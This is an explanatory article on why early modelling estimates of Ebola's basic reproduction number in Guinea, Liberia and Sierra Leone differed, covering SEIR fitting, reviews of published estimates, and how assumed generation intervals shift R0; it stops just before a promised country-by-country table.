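# Why early estimates of Ebola's basic reproduction number in West Africa differed between modelling studies

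## The reproduction number and the start of the West African epidemic

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people that one infected person infects in a population with no immunity and no control measures. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Epidemiologists try to estimate R0 early because it indicates how much transmission a response has to prevent.

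The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone prompted an unusual number of estimates of the basic reproduction number (R0). *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling papers and found 24 that estimated R0 for one of the three countries or for the region. Most modellers used the same public case counts, but their estimates differed. *A review of epidemiological parameters from Ebola outbreaks* (Van Kerkhove, Bento and colleagues, 2015) reports that most estimates were between 1.2 and 2.5, with one of 8.3 for Sierra Leone.

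### The epidemic

Ebola virus passes between people mainly through contact with the body fluids of someone who has symptoms, or with the body of someone who has died of the disease. Earlier outbreaks had typically affected between one and a few hundred people, mostly in remote forested parts of central Africa. The largest, in Uganda in 2000, reached 425 cases.

The West African epidemic began in December 2013 in Guéckédou and Macenta, two districts in the south of Guinea. Nobody recognised it until March 2014, and Chowell and Nishiura (2014) point out in *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)* that chains of transmission ran essentially unchecked during those months. Guinea's health ministry notified the World Health Organization (WHO) on 23 March. Cases were also reported that month in Lofa, a district across the border in Liberia, and then in Conakry, Guinea's capital.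 In May the virus reached the districts of Kenema and Kailahun in Sierra Leone. Case numbers rose sharply from July onward in all three countries, including their capitals, according to *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2014).

WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 8 August 2014, after its emergency committee met on 6 and 7 August. It declared Guinea free of transmission on 29 December 2015. Liberia followed on 14 January 2016 and Sierra Leone on 17 March, according to *Ebola outbreak in West Africa 2013-2016 (Zaire virus)*, a summary by the European Union's disease control agency, ECDC. WHO (2016) put the final count in the three countries at 28,616 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and 11,310 deaths.

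### The quantities involved

R0 is the average number of people each early case infects, and it doesn't measure how fast the infection spreads. In *The Basic Reproductive Number of Ebola*, Chowell, Hengartner and colleagues estimated it at 1.83 for a 1995 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo (Congo). At that value, 100 early cases infect about 183 people, who infect about 335 more.

The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the average number of people each case infects at a given time, given the control measures, caution and immunity that exist then. In the Congo outbreak, Rt fell to 0.51 after responders began finding cases, tracing contacts and protecting hospital staff. At that level, 100 cases infected only about 51 other people, and the outbreak ended.

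The growth rate, r, measures an epidemic's speed as the rate per day at which new cases rise exponentially. Dividing 0.693 by r gives the doubling time. Chowell and Nishiura estimated r for Liberia in mid-2014 at 0.053 a day, a doubling time of about 13 days.

To estimate a reproduction number from a growth rate, a modeller needs the generation interval, the time from one person's infection to the infection of someone they infect. If a woman catches Ebola on 1 June and her brother catches it from her on 15 June, the generation interval is 14 days. Field teams can rarely date an infection, but patients and families often remember when a fever began. Modellers therefore often use the serial interval instead, the time from one person's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone they infect. If the woman falls ill on 10 June and her brother on 25 June, the serial interval is 15 days. Contact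 tracers in Uganda in 2000 recorded an average serial interval of 12.0 days, and the WHO Ebola Response Team found an average of 15.3 days in West Africa.

Case data can be given as incidence, the number of new cases in each day or week, or as a cumulative count, the total number of cases so far. In the week of 8 to 14 September 2014, incidence across the affected countries was 718 confirmed and probable cases, and the cumulative count was 4,507. Hospital planners need incidence because Ebola patients stayed in hospital for about a week on average, so the number of beds required was roughly equal to the number of new cases in a week. Including suspected cases, 995 patients needed care that week, and the three countries had about 610 beds.

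### The share of transmission to stop

R0 mattered to responders because it determined what fraction of infections they had to prevent to make the outbreak shrink. If a response prevents a fraction p of the infections that would otherwise occur, each case infects (1 − p) × R0 people on average. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, so p must exceed 1 − 1/R0.

The threshold is 50 per cent for an R0 of 2 and 94 per cent for measles, which has an R0 of about 17 and is therefore much harder to contain. The WHO Ebola Response Team concluded in September 2014 that transmission in West Africa had to be "a little more than halved", and that a vaccine would have the same effect if it reached more than half the population. Their highest estimate for any country was 2.02, for Sierra Leone, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent. That estimate had a 95% interval, a range built to contain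 the true value 95% of the time if the model's assumptions hold. The upper end of the interval was 2.26, which gives a threshold of 56 per cent.

The threshold is a share of transmission, which can differ a good deal from a share of patients. If a team isolates half of all patients, but only several days after symptoms begin, it prevents less than half of the infections.

### The SEIR model

Many of the 2014 estimates came from versions of the SEIR model, which moves people through four states. Everyone starts as susceptible. People who catch the virus become exposed, meaning infected but not yet able to infect others, for the latent period. They are then infectious for a time, called the infectious period, and move to the removed state when they recover or die. Because people with Ebola are unlikely to transmit it before they have symptoms, modellers usually treat the latent period as equal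 to the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms.

The simplest version of the model has three parameters: the average latent period, the average infectious period, and the transmission rate, which is the number of people one infectious person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible. R0 is the transmission rate multiplied by the infectious period. In Chowell and colleagues' fit to the Congo outbreak, the transmission rate was 0.33 per day and the infectious period was 5.61 days, giving an R0 of 1.83 when calculated from the unrounded values. This version also assumes that the population mixes uniformly, so an infectious person is equally likely to meet anyone else. Population size hardly affects the result as long as cases remain a tiny part of the population.

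A modeller enters a series of case counts, whatever is known about the durations, a starting date, and an assumption about when control measures began and how quickly they worked. A computer then tries different values for the unknown quantities until the model's curve of cases is as close as possible to the reported one. This gives an estimate of the transmission rate, and hence R0, as well as Rt for later dates and intervals around each estimate. The modeller can also run the fitted model past the last data point to produce a forecast.

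Studies differ in how many quantities they estimate from the data. Chowell and colleagues estimated five: the transmission rates before and after control, the speed of the change between them, and the latent and infectious periods. They restricted the latent period to between 1 and 21 days and the infectious period to between 3.5 and 10.7 days. Modellers with fewer data have to fix some of these quantities in advance.

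### Estimates from Congo and Uganda

Most estimates of Ebola's R0 made before 2014 came from two outbreaks. In Congo in 1995, health workers identified 315 cases, mainly in the city of Kikwit, and 81 per cent of the patients died. The first case occurred in early January, but nobody identified the virus until 9 May. It was Zaire virus, the species that later caused the West African epidemic. The outbreak in Uganda in 2000 involved a different species, Sudan virus, and killed 53 per cent of the 425 patients.

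Chowell and colleagues fitted the same SEIR model to both outbreaks and obtained an R0 of 1.83 for Congo and 1.34 for Uganda. The fitted transmission rates were similar, at 0.33 and 0.38 a day. The difference in R0 came from the infectious period, which they estimated at 5.61 days in Congo and 3.50 days in Uganda. They suggested that the difference might arise because the outbreaks involved different species of the virus. However, the Uganda infectious period is exactly the lower limit they set for the search, so the limit may have determined it as much as the data did.

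They also tested how much the Congo result depended on the latent and infectious periods. They held the growth rate at 0.07 a day and drew both periods at random from ranges reported for the first known outbreak, in 1976. Half of the resulting R0 values fell between 1.66 and 2.28, a much wider spread than the standard deviation of 0.06 around their main estimate implies.

Legrand, Grais and colleagues (2006) obtained higher estimates from the same outbreaks in *Understanding the dynamics of Ebola epidemics*. They extended the model so that patients could infect others in the community, in hospital, or after death at a traditional funeral. Their R0 was 2.7 for both outbreaks, with 95% intervals of 1.9 to 2.8 for Congo and 2.5 to 4.1 for Uganda. Funerals contributed 1.8 of the 2.7 in Congo, while transmission in the community contributed 2.6 in Uganda. These components were poorly determined,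 with the interval for funerals in Congo running from 0 to 2.3.

Legrand and colleagues had also assumed longer durations. They used an incubation period of 12 days for Uganda, compared with 3.35 days in Chowell and colleagues' fit, and assumed that survivors remained infectious for 10 days. With longer durations, each case must infect more people to produce the same growth in cases, so these assumptions probably explain part of the gap between 1.34 and 2.7. The gap would have been large for a response team, which would have needed to prevent more than 25 per cent of transmission to control the epidemic at 1.34, but more than 63 per cent at 2.7.

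*Potential for large outbreaks of Ebola virus disease* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2014) tabulated six published estimates of the reproduction number for the Congo outbreak, from 1.38 to 3.65, and three for the Uganda outbreak, from 1.34 to 2.7. Estimates for the same outbreak had therefore already differed, even years after it ended and with complete or nearly complete case records.

Camacho and colleagues also estimated R0 for the 1976 outbreak in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and their results show how much it can depend on the setting. The overall R0 was 4.71, of which 3.32 came from contaminated syringes at a mission hospital that issued only five syringes a day for its outpatients. Person-to-person transmission, including at funerals, contributed 1.34 (interval 0.92 to 2.11). The overall figure applies to a district with that hospital and would be a poor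 guide to transmission where nobody reuses needles.

### What modellers had in August 2014

When WHO declared the emergency, outside modellers could obtain little beyond the cumulative case and death counts that WHO and the health ministries published for each country. These counts often came as PDFs, which modellers and other analysts transcribed into usable tables. *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (Fisman, Khoo and colleagues, 2014) described other epidemiological data as limited at the end of August. Modellers continued to depend on public data, and 54 of the 66 papers that Chretien and colleagues reviewed used only epidemic data that others had already made public.

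The case totals combined confirmed, probable and suspected cases. A confirmed case had a positive laboratory test. A probable case was either a suspected patient whom a clinician had evaluated or someone who had died of suspected Ebola without being tested but had a link to a confirmed case. The definition of a suspected case was broad and included anyone with a sudden high fever who had been in contact with a case or with a dead or sick animal; anyone with a sudden high fever and at least three symptoms from a list that included headache, vomiting and diarrhoea; and anyone who had unexplained bleeding or died suddenly without explanation.

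The affected countries also kept more detailed databases of individual patients, with dates of first symptoms and, for some, the names of possible sources of infection. They gave these records to WHO, and the WHO Ebola Response Team used 4,010 of them in the analysis it published on 23 September. Outside groups could use the published averages, but the records themselves were still not public when Chretien and colleagues wrote at the end of 2015.

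In an early study, *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, Althaus (2014) fitted an SEIR model to WHO's cumulative totals alone. These ran from 22 March, when Guinea had reported 49 cases and 29 deaths, to 20 August, when the case counts were 607 in Guinea, 910 in Sierra Leone and 1,082 in Liberia. There were too few data points to estimate every quantity in the model, so Althaus set the date of the first case in Guinea at 2 December 2013, assumed that control measures began with the first case in each country, and took the latent and infectious periods, 5.3 and 5.61 days, from Chowell and colleagues' fit to the Congo outbreak. Althaus then estimated the transmission rate, the share of patients who died, how quickly control measures reduced transmission, and the dates on which the outbreaks in Sierra Leone and Liberia began.

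For Guinea, the fitted transmission rate was 0.27 a day. Multiplying it by an infectious period of 5.61 days gives an R0 of 1.51. The infectious period was taken from an outbreak in another country nineteen years earlier.

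## How far the estimates differed

Althaus published an estimate of 1.51 for Guinea on 2 September 2014. Six days later, Fisman and colleagues published an estimate of 2.46, based on WHO case counts that ended only two days after Althaus's. Dozens of other estimates followed, and several teams of reviewers later collected them. One team called the estimates "reasonably consistent", while another called them "highly variable".

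### How the reviewers collected the estimates

Van Kerkhove and colleagues searched seven databases and search engines between August 2014 and February 2015 for primary reports on human outbreaks with at least five cases. They included 49 papers, covering outbreaks since 1976. They reprinted each estimate with its interval rather than combining the results statistically, so their tables make it easy to compare studies.

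Chretien and colleagues searched PubMed on 24 September 2015 and found 66 papers that applied a quantitative model to data from the West African Ebola epidemic. Of these, 41 dealt with some form of reproduction number, including 24 that estimated R0. They left Fisman and colleagues' estimate of 8.33 for Sierra Leone out of their chart as an outlier, but noted that studies using the same data sources at about the same time had reported varied results.

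Wong, Bui and colleagues (2017), in *A systematic review of early modelling studies of Ebola virus disease*, searched three databases for English-language papers from January 2014 to December 2015. They kept 41 of the 874 results, all studies that used a model to forecast the epidemic or estimate quantities such as R0. They excluded papers that only compared control measures and those that worked from the virus's genetic sequences. Of the 41 studies, 29 estimated R0. They also covered Nigeria, where a traveller from Liberia started an outbreak of 20 cases.

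Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) searched much more broadly for *Ebola Virus Disease mathematical models and epidemiological parameters*. They looked for peer-reviewed papers in English on any Ebola outbreak, published before 7 July 2023, and extracted data from 522. They scored each paper with a quality questionnaire and excluded those scoring below 50 per cent from their main results. This left 71 central estimates of R0 (a study's best single value, without its interval) from 52 studies, ranging from 0.05 to 12. Of these estimates, 58 were for West Africa, including the lowest and highest, and the intervals around these 58 ranged from 0 to 18.5.

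Another review, *The basic reproduction number (R0) of ebola virus disease* (2024), covers much the same period, up to February 2023, but leaves out studies that reported only Rt. It contains 97 estimates from 53 studies. For 27 of these studies, the reviewers calculated pooled means, which give more weight to more precise estimates. The table compares their results with the medians from Wong and colleagues. The "middle half" is the interquartile range, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the estimates.

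| Country | Wong and colleagues: median (middle half) | *The basic reproduction number (R0) of ebola virus disease*: pooled mean (95% interval) | Same review: lowest and highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.30 (1.24–1.51) | 1.44 (1.29–1.60) | 1.1–7 |
| Liberia | 1.84 (1.69–2.10) | 1.83 (1.61–2.05) | 1.13–5 |
| Sierra Leone | 1.70 (1.34–2.05) | 1.73 (1.47–2.0) | 1.14–8.33 |
| Nigeria | 9.01 | 9.38 (4.16–14.59) | 1.2–10.0 |

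For Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the two sets of averages differ by at most 0.14. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it means that the typical value depends little on the method of averaging. The individual estimates vary much more. In each of the three countries, the highest is more than four times the lowest, as the last column shows.

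The pooled analysis also gave an I², the share of the variation between estimates that sampling error within the studies cannot explain, of 99.99 per cent. It was this high partly because the studies reported very narrow intervals, so even modest differences between their estimates were larger than sampling error would explain.

### Estimates from individual studies

Van Kerkhove and colleagues' tables include several early estimates besides those of Althaus, Fisman and colleagues and the WHO Ebola Response Team. Gomes and colleagues estimated R0 for the region in a study of international spread. Rivers and colleagues modelled control measures in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and Webb and colleagues modelled contact tracing in the same countries. In *Estimating the basic reproductive ratio for the Ebola outbreak*, Khan, Naveed and colleagues (2015) fitted an SEIR model to case counts from the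 US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The last row of the table below comes from *Effect of sexual transmission on the West Africa Ebola outbreak in 2014*, a later study that used data from the first year of the epidemic. Figures in brackets are 95% intervals, and values without brackets have no interval in these sources.

| Study | Last data, 2014 | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone | Countries combined |
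|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues | 9 August | – | – | – | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.0) and 2.1 (1.9 to 2.4) |
| Althaus | 20 August | 1.51 (1.50 to 1.52) | 1.59 (1.57 to 1.60) | 2.53 (2.41 to 2.67) | – |
| Fisman and colleagues | 22 August | 2.46 | 1.72 | 8.33 | 1.78 |
| WHO Ebola Response Team | 14 September | 1.71 (1.44 to 2.01) | 1.83 (1.72 to 1.94) | 2.02 (1.79 to 2.26) | – |
| Webb and colleagues | 23 September | – | 1.54 | 1.26 | – |
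| Khan and colleagues, uncorrected counts | 1 October | – | 1.76 | 1.49 | – |
| Rivers and colleagues | 5 October | – | 2.22 | 1.78 | – |
| *Effect of sexual transmission on the West Africa Ebola outbreak in 2014* | 25 October | 1.487 (1.477 to 1.499) | 1.82 (1.77 to 1.83) | 1.67 (1.59 to 1.76) | – |

Gomes and colleagues reported two estimates because they used two models. An SEIR model gave 2.1. A model that separated transmission in the community, in hospitals and at funerals gave 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, which add up to 1.8.

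### Why the reviewers' verdicts differ

Wong and colleagues judged consistency by the median and the spread of the middle half of the estimates. The medians for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone lie between 1.30 and 1.84, and the middle half of the estimates for each country spans at most 0.71. The median R0 was 1.73 for models without separate hospital or funeral transmission and 1.78 for models with both. It was 1.90 for models that allowed for under-reporting and 1.71 for the others. Neither difference between model types was statistically significant.

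The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a real one, because dividing 29 studies into several groups makes each group small, and a test on small groups can easily miss a real difference. The studies also shared much of their data. Of the 41 in the review, 31 used WHO case data. Wong and colleagues suggest that models gave similar answers because modellers fitted them to the same data and adjusted the other quantities until they matched. An error in the WHO counts could therefore have shifted many of the estimates together.

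Nash and colleagues based their description on the full range, which depends entirely on the lowest and highest values. Adding studies can widen it but never narrow it. For example, the seven estimates for Sierra Leone in the table above range from 1.26 to 8.33, with a median of 1.78. Without Fisman and colleagues' 8.33, the range shrinks to 1.26 to 2.53, while the median only falls to 1.73.

The inclusion rules also differed. Nash and colleagues covered seven and a half more years of publications and included estimates from genetic sequences, which Wong and colleagues had excluded. Nash and colleagues also included outbreaks outside West Africa, but those outbreaks can't explain the width of the range, since their R0 estimates ranged only from 1.1 to 7.7.

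The lowest value, 0.05, can't be an R0 for the whole epidemic, because 20 cases would then infect only one other person between them, and the epidemic caused more than 28,000 cases. In their summary table, Nash and colleagues do not name the studies behind 0.05 and 12. They list both values among 27 West African entries whose type of average was unspecified or was neither a mean nor a median. They explain that some entries combine several values, such as those for different countries or dates, into one range.

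Values below 1 are unsurprising for a single district, a late period or one route of transmission, such as the 0.4 that Gomes and colleagues attributed to hospitals. The other 2024 review excluded studies that reported only Rt, and its lowest country estimate was 1.1. At least the low end of Nash and colleagues' range therefore probably reflects differences in what the studies measured. The high end is harder to explain this way, because the other review also contains values up to 10.

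Most of the studies now available gave an R0 between about 1.3 and 2.1. In September 2014, however, responders had only a handful of estimates, and those for Sierra Leone included 2.53, 8.33 and, from 23 September, 2.02. Responders could not yet know which of these would turn out to be unusual.

### Differences between countries

Some of the spread could reflect real differences in transmission, because people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone lived, travelled and sought care in different conditions. Althaus suggested that differences in population structure or mobility might explain the higher R0 in Sierra Leone. Wong and colleagues compared the countries' medians in pairs and found a significant difference only between Guinea and Liberia.

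The ranking of the countries by R0 also differed between studies. In the table of individual studies, Sierra Leone has the highest R0 in every study with country estimates and data ending by 14 September, while Liberia has a higher R0 than Sierra Leone in all four with later data. Seven studies are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, but changes in transmission over time are a plausible explanation.

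According to Van Kerkhove and colleagues' tables, Sierra Leone had both the highest R0 and the lowest Rt (1.38) of the WHO Ebola Response Team's estimates, so transmission there had apparently slowed. Transmission in Liberia rose instead. *Temporal Course of 2014 Ebola Virus Disease (EVD) Outbreak in West Africa*, which compares reproduction numbers from successive periods, puts Liberia's peak in August and September, when the average reproduction number was 2.09 to 2.22.

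R0 by definition describes transmission before any control, but estimates of it can depend on when a study's data end. A model without control measures fits the whole series with a single transmission rate, so if transmission slows partway through, the fitted rate is lower than the rate at the start. The model in *Effect of sexual transmission on the West Africa Ebola outbreak in 2014* included no interventions and used data up to 25 October, which may have lowered its estimate for Sierra Leone, 1.67. Althaus's model allowed transmission in Sierra Leone to decline from the first case onward, and its estimate of 2.53 refers to the level at the start.

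Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, tracked the epidemic's main characteristics over time. They found that it was still growing in the region but showed some signs of slowing in Liberia. A reproduction number estimated for a particular date is closer in meaning to Rt than to R0, so treating it as R0 makes the estimates look more scattered than they are.

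### Differences between studies of the same country

Estimates varied widely even for the same country, so real differences between countries do not fully explain the spread. The clearest example is the pair of studies by Althaus and by Fisman and colleagues, which both used cumulative counts that came from WHO and had last data two days apart. Their respective estimates were close for Liberia (1.59 and 1.72) but differed more for Guinea (1.51 and 2.46) and Sierra Leone (2.53 and 8.33). New cases or a different reporting system cannot account for gaps this large, so they must come from the models and their assumptions.

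Fisman and colleagues' result for Sierra Leone came from a model that combined very fast initial growth with equally rapid control. They questioned whether this reflected the disease or artefacts of surveillance and reporting. Their estimate for the countries combined was much more stable, staying between 1.66 and 2.19 when they varied the generation time, the outbreak's starting point and the amount of under-reporting, or fitted the model to deaths or to laboratory-confirmed cases alone.

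Estimates for Liberia also varied, though less. The table's values range from 1.54 to 2.22, and *Understanding Ebola*, an overview of the epidemic, cites an estimate of 1.36. For Sierra Leone, the overview cites an estimate of 1.4 from a model in which people mix mainly within social clusters, while the WHO team and Althaus estimated 2.02 and 2.53. Khan and colleagues got different results from the same model depending on which case counts they used. When they used counts that the CDC had corrected for under-reporting, their R0 rose from 1.76 to 1.9 in Liberia and fell from 1.49 to 1.37 in Sierra Leone.

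Some estimates describe only part of a country. Lewnard and colleagues estimated 2.49 for Montserrado, the Liberian county that contains the capital, Monrovia, using data up to 23 September. The WHO team estimated 1.83 for the whole of Liberia. In Guinea, the local and national estimates agreed, with Faye and colleagues estimating 1.7 for Conakry and the WHO team 1.71 for the country.

### Intervals that do not overlap

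Two studies' central estimates can differ without conflicting if each study's interval includes the other's estimate. Faye and colleagues' interval for Conakry, 1.2 to 2.3, is compatible with nearly every national estimate for Guinea, but many of the other intervals were far narrower.

The estimates conflict most for Sierra Leone, where three studies in the table give intervals that do not overlap: 1.59 to 1.76, 1.79 to 2.26, and 2.41 to 2.67. If the three studies measured the same quantity, at least two of the intervals must miss the true value. For Liberia, Althaus's interval ends at 1.60, while the WHO team's begins at 1.72.

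The conflict between the two estimates for Guinea is trivial. Althaus's interval began at 1.50 and the one in *Effect of sexual transmission on the West Africa Ebola outbreak in 2014* ended at 1.499, so rounding alone could decide whether they overlap. The central estimates imply that 34 and 33 per cent of transmission had to be prevented, a difference too small for responders to act on. The WHO team's interval, 1.44 to 2.01, contains both estimates and implies that between 31 and 50 per cent of transmission had to be prevented.

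The estimates differed most for Nigeria. Van Kerkhove and colleagues list one of 9.0 (interval 5.2 to 15.6) and another of 1.2 (interval 0.67 to 1.96). The higher one estimates how many people the traveller from Liberia infected, which is weak evidence of how many an average case infects.

Each interval is calculated as if its model's assumptions were true. So if two studies' intervals do not overlap, either the studies were measuring different things, or at least one of them relied on a wrong assumption or understated its uncertainty.

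### What the spread meant for control

Even the spread that Wong and colleagues considered small made a large difference to how much transmission responders had to prevent. For the outbreak to start shrinking, they would have to prevent 23 per cent of transmission at the median R0 of 1.30 for Guinea, and 46 per cent at the median of 1.84 for Liberia. If they prevented only 23 per cent where R0 was 1.84, each case would still infect 1.42 people on average and the epidemic would continue to grow.

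The difference also compounds with each generation of infections. Suppose 100 people are infected, nobody intervenes and the generation interval is 15 days. The fifth generation, 75 days later, would have about 370 new cases with an R0 of 1.30 and about 2,100 with an R0 of 1.84.

Differences between estimates for a single country could matter as much as differences between countries. The middle half of the estimates for Sierra Leone ranged from 1.34 to 2.05, a wider gap than that between the medians for Guinea and Liberia. Ending the epidemic would require cutting transmission by more than 25 per cent at the lower value and more than 51 per cent at the higher. A planner who relied on the lower figure when the higher one was correct would have aimed for about half the necessary reduction.

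The WHO team's advice that transmission had to be "a little more than halved" was fairly robust to this kind of error. Preventing 53 per cent of transmission is enough for any R0 up to 2.12, a range that includes the middle half of the estimates for all three countries. But Althaus's estimate of 2.53 for Sierra Leone would have required preventing 60 per cent, and Fisman and colleagues' 8.33 would have required 88 per cent.

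## The assumed time between infections

For Liberia, Althaus estimated an R0 of 1.59 and the WHO Ebola Response Team estimated 1.83. Gaps like this can arise when modellers assume different generation intervals to convert a growth rate into R0.

In mid-2014, new cases in Liberia doubled every 13 days. If people passed on the virus exactly 13 days after catching it, each must have infected two others. If they passed it on after 26 days, the epidemic doubled twice in that time, so each must have infected four. Both assumptions fit the case counts equally well.

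### From a growth rate to R0

Epidemiologists have used more than one formula to calculate R from an epidemic's growth rate. In *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) compared two common ones, R = 1 + r × m and R = exp(r × m), where r is the growth rate and m is the mean generation interval. For hepatitis C, with a growth rate of 0.096 a year and a mean interval of 20 years, the first gives 2.9 and the second 6.8. Wallinga and Lipsitch showed that both formulas follow from a single equation, which demographers use to relate births to population growth. The formulas differ only in how much they assume the interval varies from one infection to the next.

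The derivation starts from the fact that everyone infected today caught the virus from someone infected earlier. If new infections grow at a rate *r* per day, the number of people infected *a* days ago was exp(−*r* × *a*) times today's number. At Liberia's growth rate of 0.053 per day, for example, the number infected 10 days ago was 59 per cent of today's.

Each of those people infects R0 others in total, and a fraction g(a) of these infections happen a days after the person's own. For every new infection today, people infected a days ago therefore account for R0 × g(a) × exp(−r × a). Adding up these contributions over all values of a must give exactly 1:

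1 = R0 × the sum over a of g(a) × exp(−r × a)

The sum is the average of exp(−r × T), where T is the generation interval. Statisticians write this average as E[exp(−r × T)], which gives:

R0 = 1 / E[exp(−r × T)]

The equation holds while growth is steadily exponential, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and people don't change their behaviour.

To apply it, a modeller has to choose a distribution for T. A common choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves with a longer tail on the right, which the mean m and the standard deviation s fully determine. For a gamma distribution, the equation becomes:

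R0 = (1 + r × s²/m)^(m²/s²)

The two older formulas are special cases of this formula. It reduces to 1 + r × m when s equals m, which means the interval is very variable, and approaches exp(r × m) as s shrinks towards zero, which means the interval becomes constant.

An SEIR model has a generation interval built into it. In the standard version, people leave the exposed and infectious states at constant rates, so both durations follow exponential distributions, with many short values and a few very long ones. The generation interval then has the same distribution as the sum of the two durations, and its mean is the average latent period plus the average infectious period. Because the durations are independent, the average of exp(−r × T) is the product of one term for each state, and the equation becomes:

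R0 = (1 + r × latent period) × (1 + r × infectious period)

A modeller who fixes the latent and infectious periods in advance also fixes the generation interval, even if the paper never mentions one. Althaus's latent period of 5.3 days and infectious period of 5.61 days imply a mean generation interval of 10.9 days.

### The effect of length and spread

Assuming a longer generation interval raises the estimate of R0 because the epidemic has more time to grow between one generation of cases and the next. Assuming more variation around the same mean interval lowers the estimate. Suppose that cases grow at 0.053 a day and every generation interval is exactly 15 days. R0 is then 2.21. If half the intervals are 10 days and half are 20 days, the mean is unchanged but R0 is 2.14. If half are 5 days and half are 25 days, R0 is 1.94.

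For a given growth rate r and mean interval m, R0 is lower when the intervals between infections vary more. Early infections start new chains of transmission sooner, and the extra cases in those chains more than make up for the delay in the slower ones, so each case needs to infect fewer people to produce the same growth. R0 is therefore highest when all intervals are equal. Wallinga and Lipsitch proved that, in a growing epidemic, exp(r × m) is an upper limit on R0 for any distribution of intervals with mean m.

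The spread of serial intervals matters most when it is large compared with the doubling time. Wallinga and Lipsitch calculated that the upper limit for the reproduction number is less than 5 per cent too high if the standard deviation is below 46 per cent of the doubling time. In their example, the 1918 influenza pandemic, the doubling time was about 3.5 days and the standard deviation was 0.93 days. Different assumptions about the distribution gave reproduction numbers between 1.57 and 1.77. For Liberia, with a doubling time of about 13 days, the cut-off is 6 days. The standard deviation was 5.2 days in Uganda in 2000 but 9.3 days in the WHO team's West African data, so the spread has a larger effect with the West African data.

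### Liberia's growth rate under four assumptions

The table applies the formulas to Liberia's growth rate of 0.053 a day. The first row uses the durations that Althaus took from the Congo outbreak. The last row uses an infectious period of 6 days and a latent period of 11 days, which is close to the WHO team's estimate of 11.4 days for the incubation period.

| Assumed interval | Mean (days) | R0 | Share of transmission to prevent |
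|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR model, 5.3 and 5.61 days | 10.9 | 1.66 | 40% |
| Uganda serial interval, standard deviation 5.2 days | 12.0 | 1.83 | 45% |
| WHO serial interval, standard deviation 9.3 days | 15.3 | 2.03 | 51% |
| SEIR model, 11 and 6 days | 17.0 | 2.09 | 52% |

Changing only the assumed time between infections moves R0 from 1.66 to 2.09. This range is about as wide as the middle half of the published estimates for Liberia, which ranged from 1.69 to 2.10 in Wong and colleagues' review.

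The WHO interval has a longer mean than the Uganda interval, which raises the estimate of R0, but it also has a wider spread, which lowers it. With the Uganda standard deviation of 5.2 days, the WHO mean would give an R0 of 2.17, and the wider spread reduces this to 2.03. The same effect explains why R0 in the last row is only slightly higher than in the WHO row, since an SEIR model with these durations has a standard deviation of about 12.5 days.

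The exact shape of the distribution matters less here. A Weibull distribution, another family of curves for durations, gives the figure of 1.83 for the Uganda interval, and a gamma distribution with a mean of 12.0 days and a standard deviation of 5.2 days gives 1.82. Similarly, Park, Champredon and colleagues (2019) used Ebola, rabies and measles as examples and found that the mean and variance of the interval are often enough to link growth to the reproduction number.

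By these formulas, the difference in assumed intervals is more than large enough to account for the gap between the two published estimates for Liberia, 1.59 from Althaus and 1.83 from the WHO team. In an SEIR model with Althaus's durations, an R0 of 1.59 corresponds to an initial growth rate of 0.048 a day. Combining that growth rate with the WHO interval gives an R0 of 1.91.

The assumed time between infections can't explain the gap for Sierra Leone. Althaus used the same short durations there, which should have given a lower R0 than the WHO team's 2.02, but the estimate was 2.53. Something else must have raised it by more than the short interval lowered it.

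### A published value above the upper limit

Chowell and Nishiura used the same growth rate and the Uganda interval for Liberia but reported an R0 of 1.96 rather than 1.83. This can't be right, because the highest possible value for an interval with that mean is about 1.90. Their two estimates for Sierra Leone, which cover an early phase of fast growth and a later, slower one, are also above the highest possible values.

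The table compares the published values with values recalculated from the paper's growth rates and Weibull distribution. The values in the last column come from averaging exp(+r × T) instead of dividing 1 by the average of exp(−r × T).

| | Growth rate per day | Published R0 | Upper limit | 1 / E[exp(−r × T)] | E[exp(+r × T)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 0.053 | 1.96 | 1.90 | 1.83 | 1.97 |
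| Sierra Leone, early | 0.085 | 3.07 | 2.79 | 2.56 | 3.07 |
| Sierra Leone, late | 0.021 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1.30 |

All three published values match the last column, except for a difference of 0.01 for Liberia that rounding of the growth rate can explain. The ends of the published 95% intervals also match this calculation to within about 0.02. The most likely explanation is a reversed sign. The two calculations agree if the time between infections is always the same. Otherwise, the one with the reversed sign gives too high a result, and a wider spread of times raises that result when it should lower it.

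This calculation is new, and a search of PubMed Central found no published correction. The difference is small for Liberia, where a reproduction number of 1.96 implies preventing 49 per cent of transmission and 1.83 implies preventing 45 per cent. It is larger for the early phase in Sierra Leone, where the corresponding figures are 67 and 61 per cent.

### How the WHO team measured the interval

Many later studies took their interval from *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa*, the WHO team's paper of September 2014. From its patient records, the team selected 92 pairs of linked patients in which the later patient reported only one direct contact, so the source of infection was reasonably clear. It counted the days between the two patients' first symptoms and fitted a gamma distribution with a mean of 15.3 days and a standard deviation of 9.3 days.

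With 92 pairs, sampling error alone makes the mean uncertain by about 1.9 days in either direction. The team used the same interval for every country, although pairs from different countries gave quite different intervals. The table shows the effect of using each country's own interval instead. The last two columns use growth rates calculated from the team's published doubling times of 17.5 days for Guinea, 15.8 for Liberia and 12.8 for Sierra Leone.

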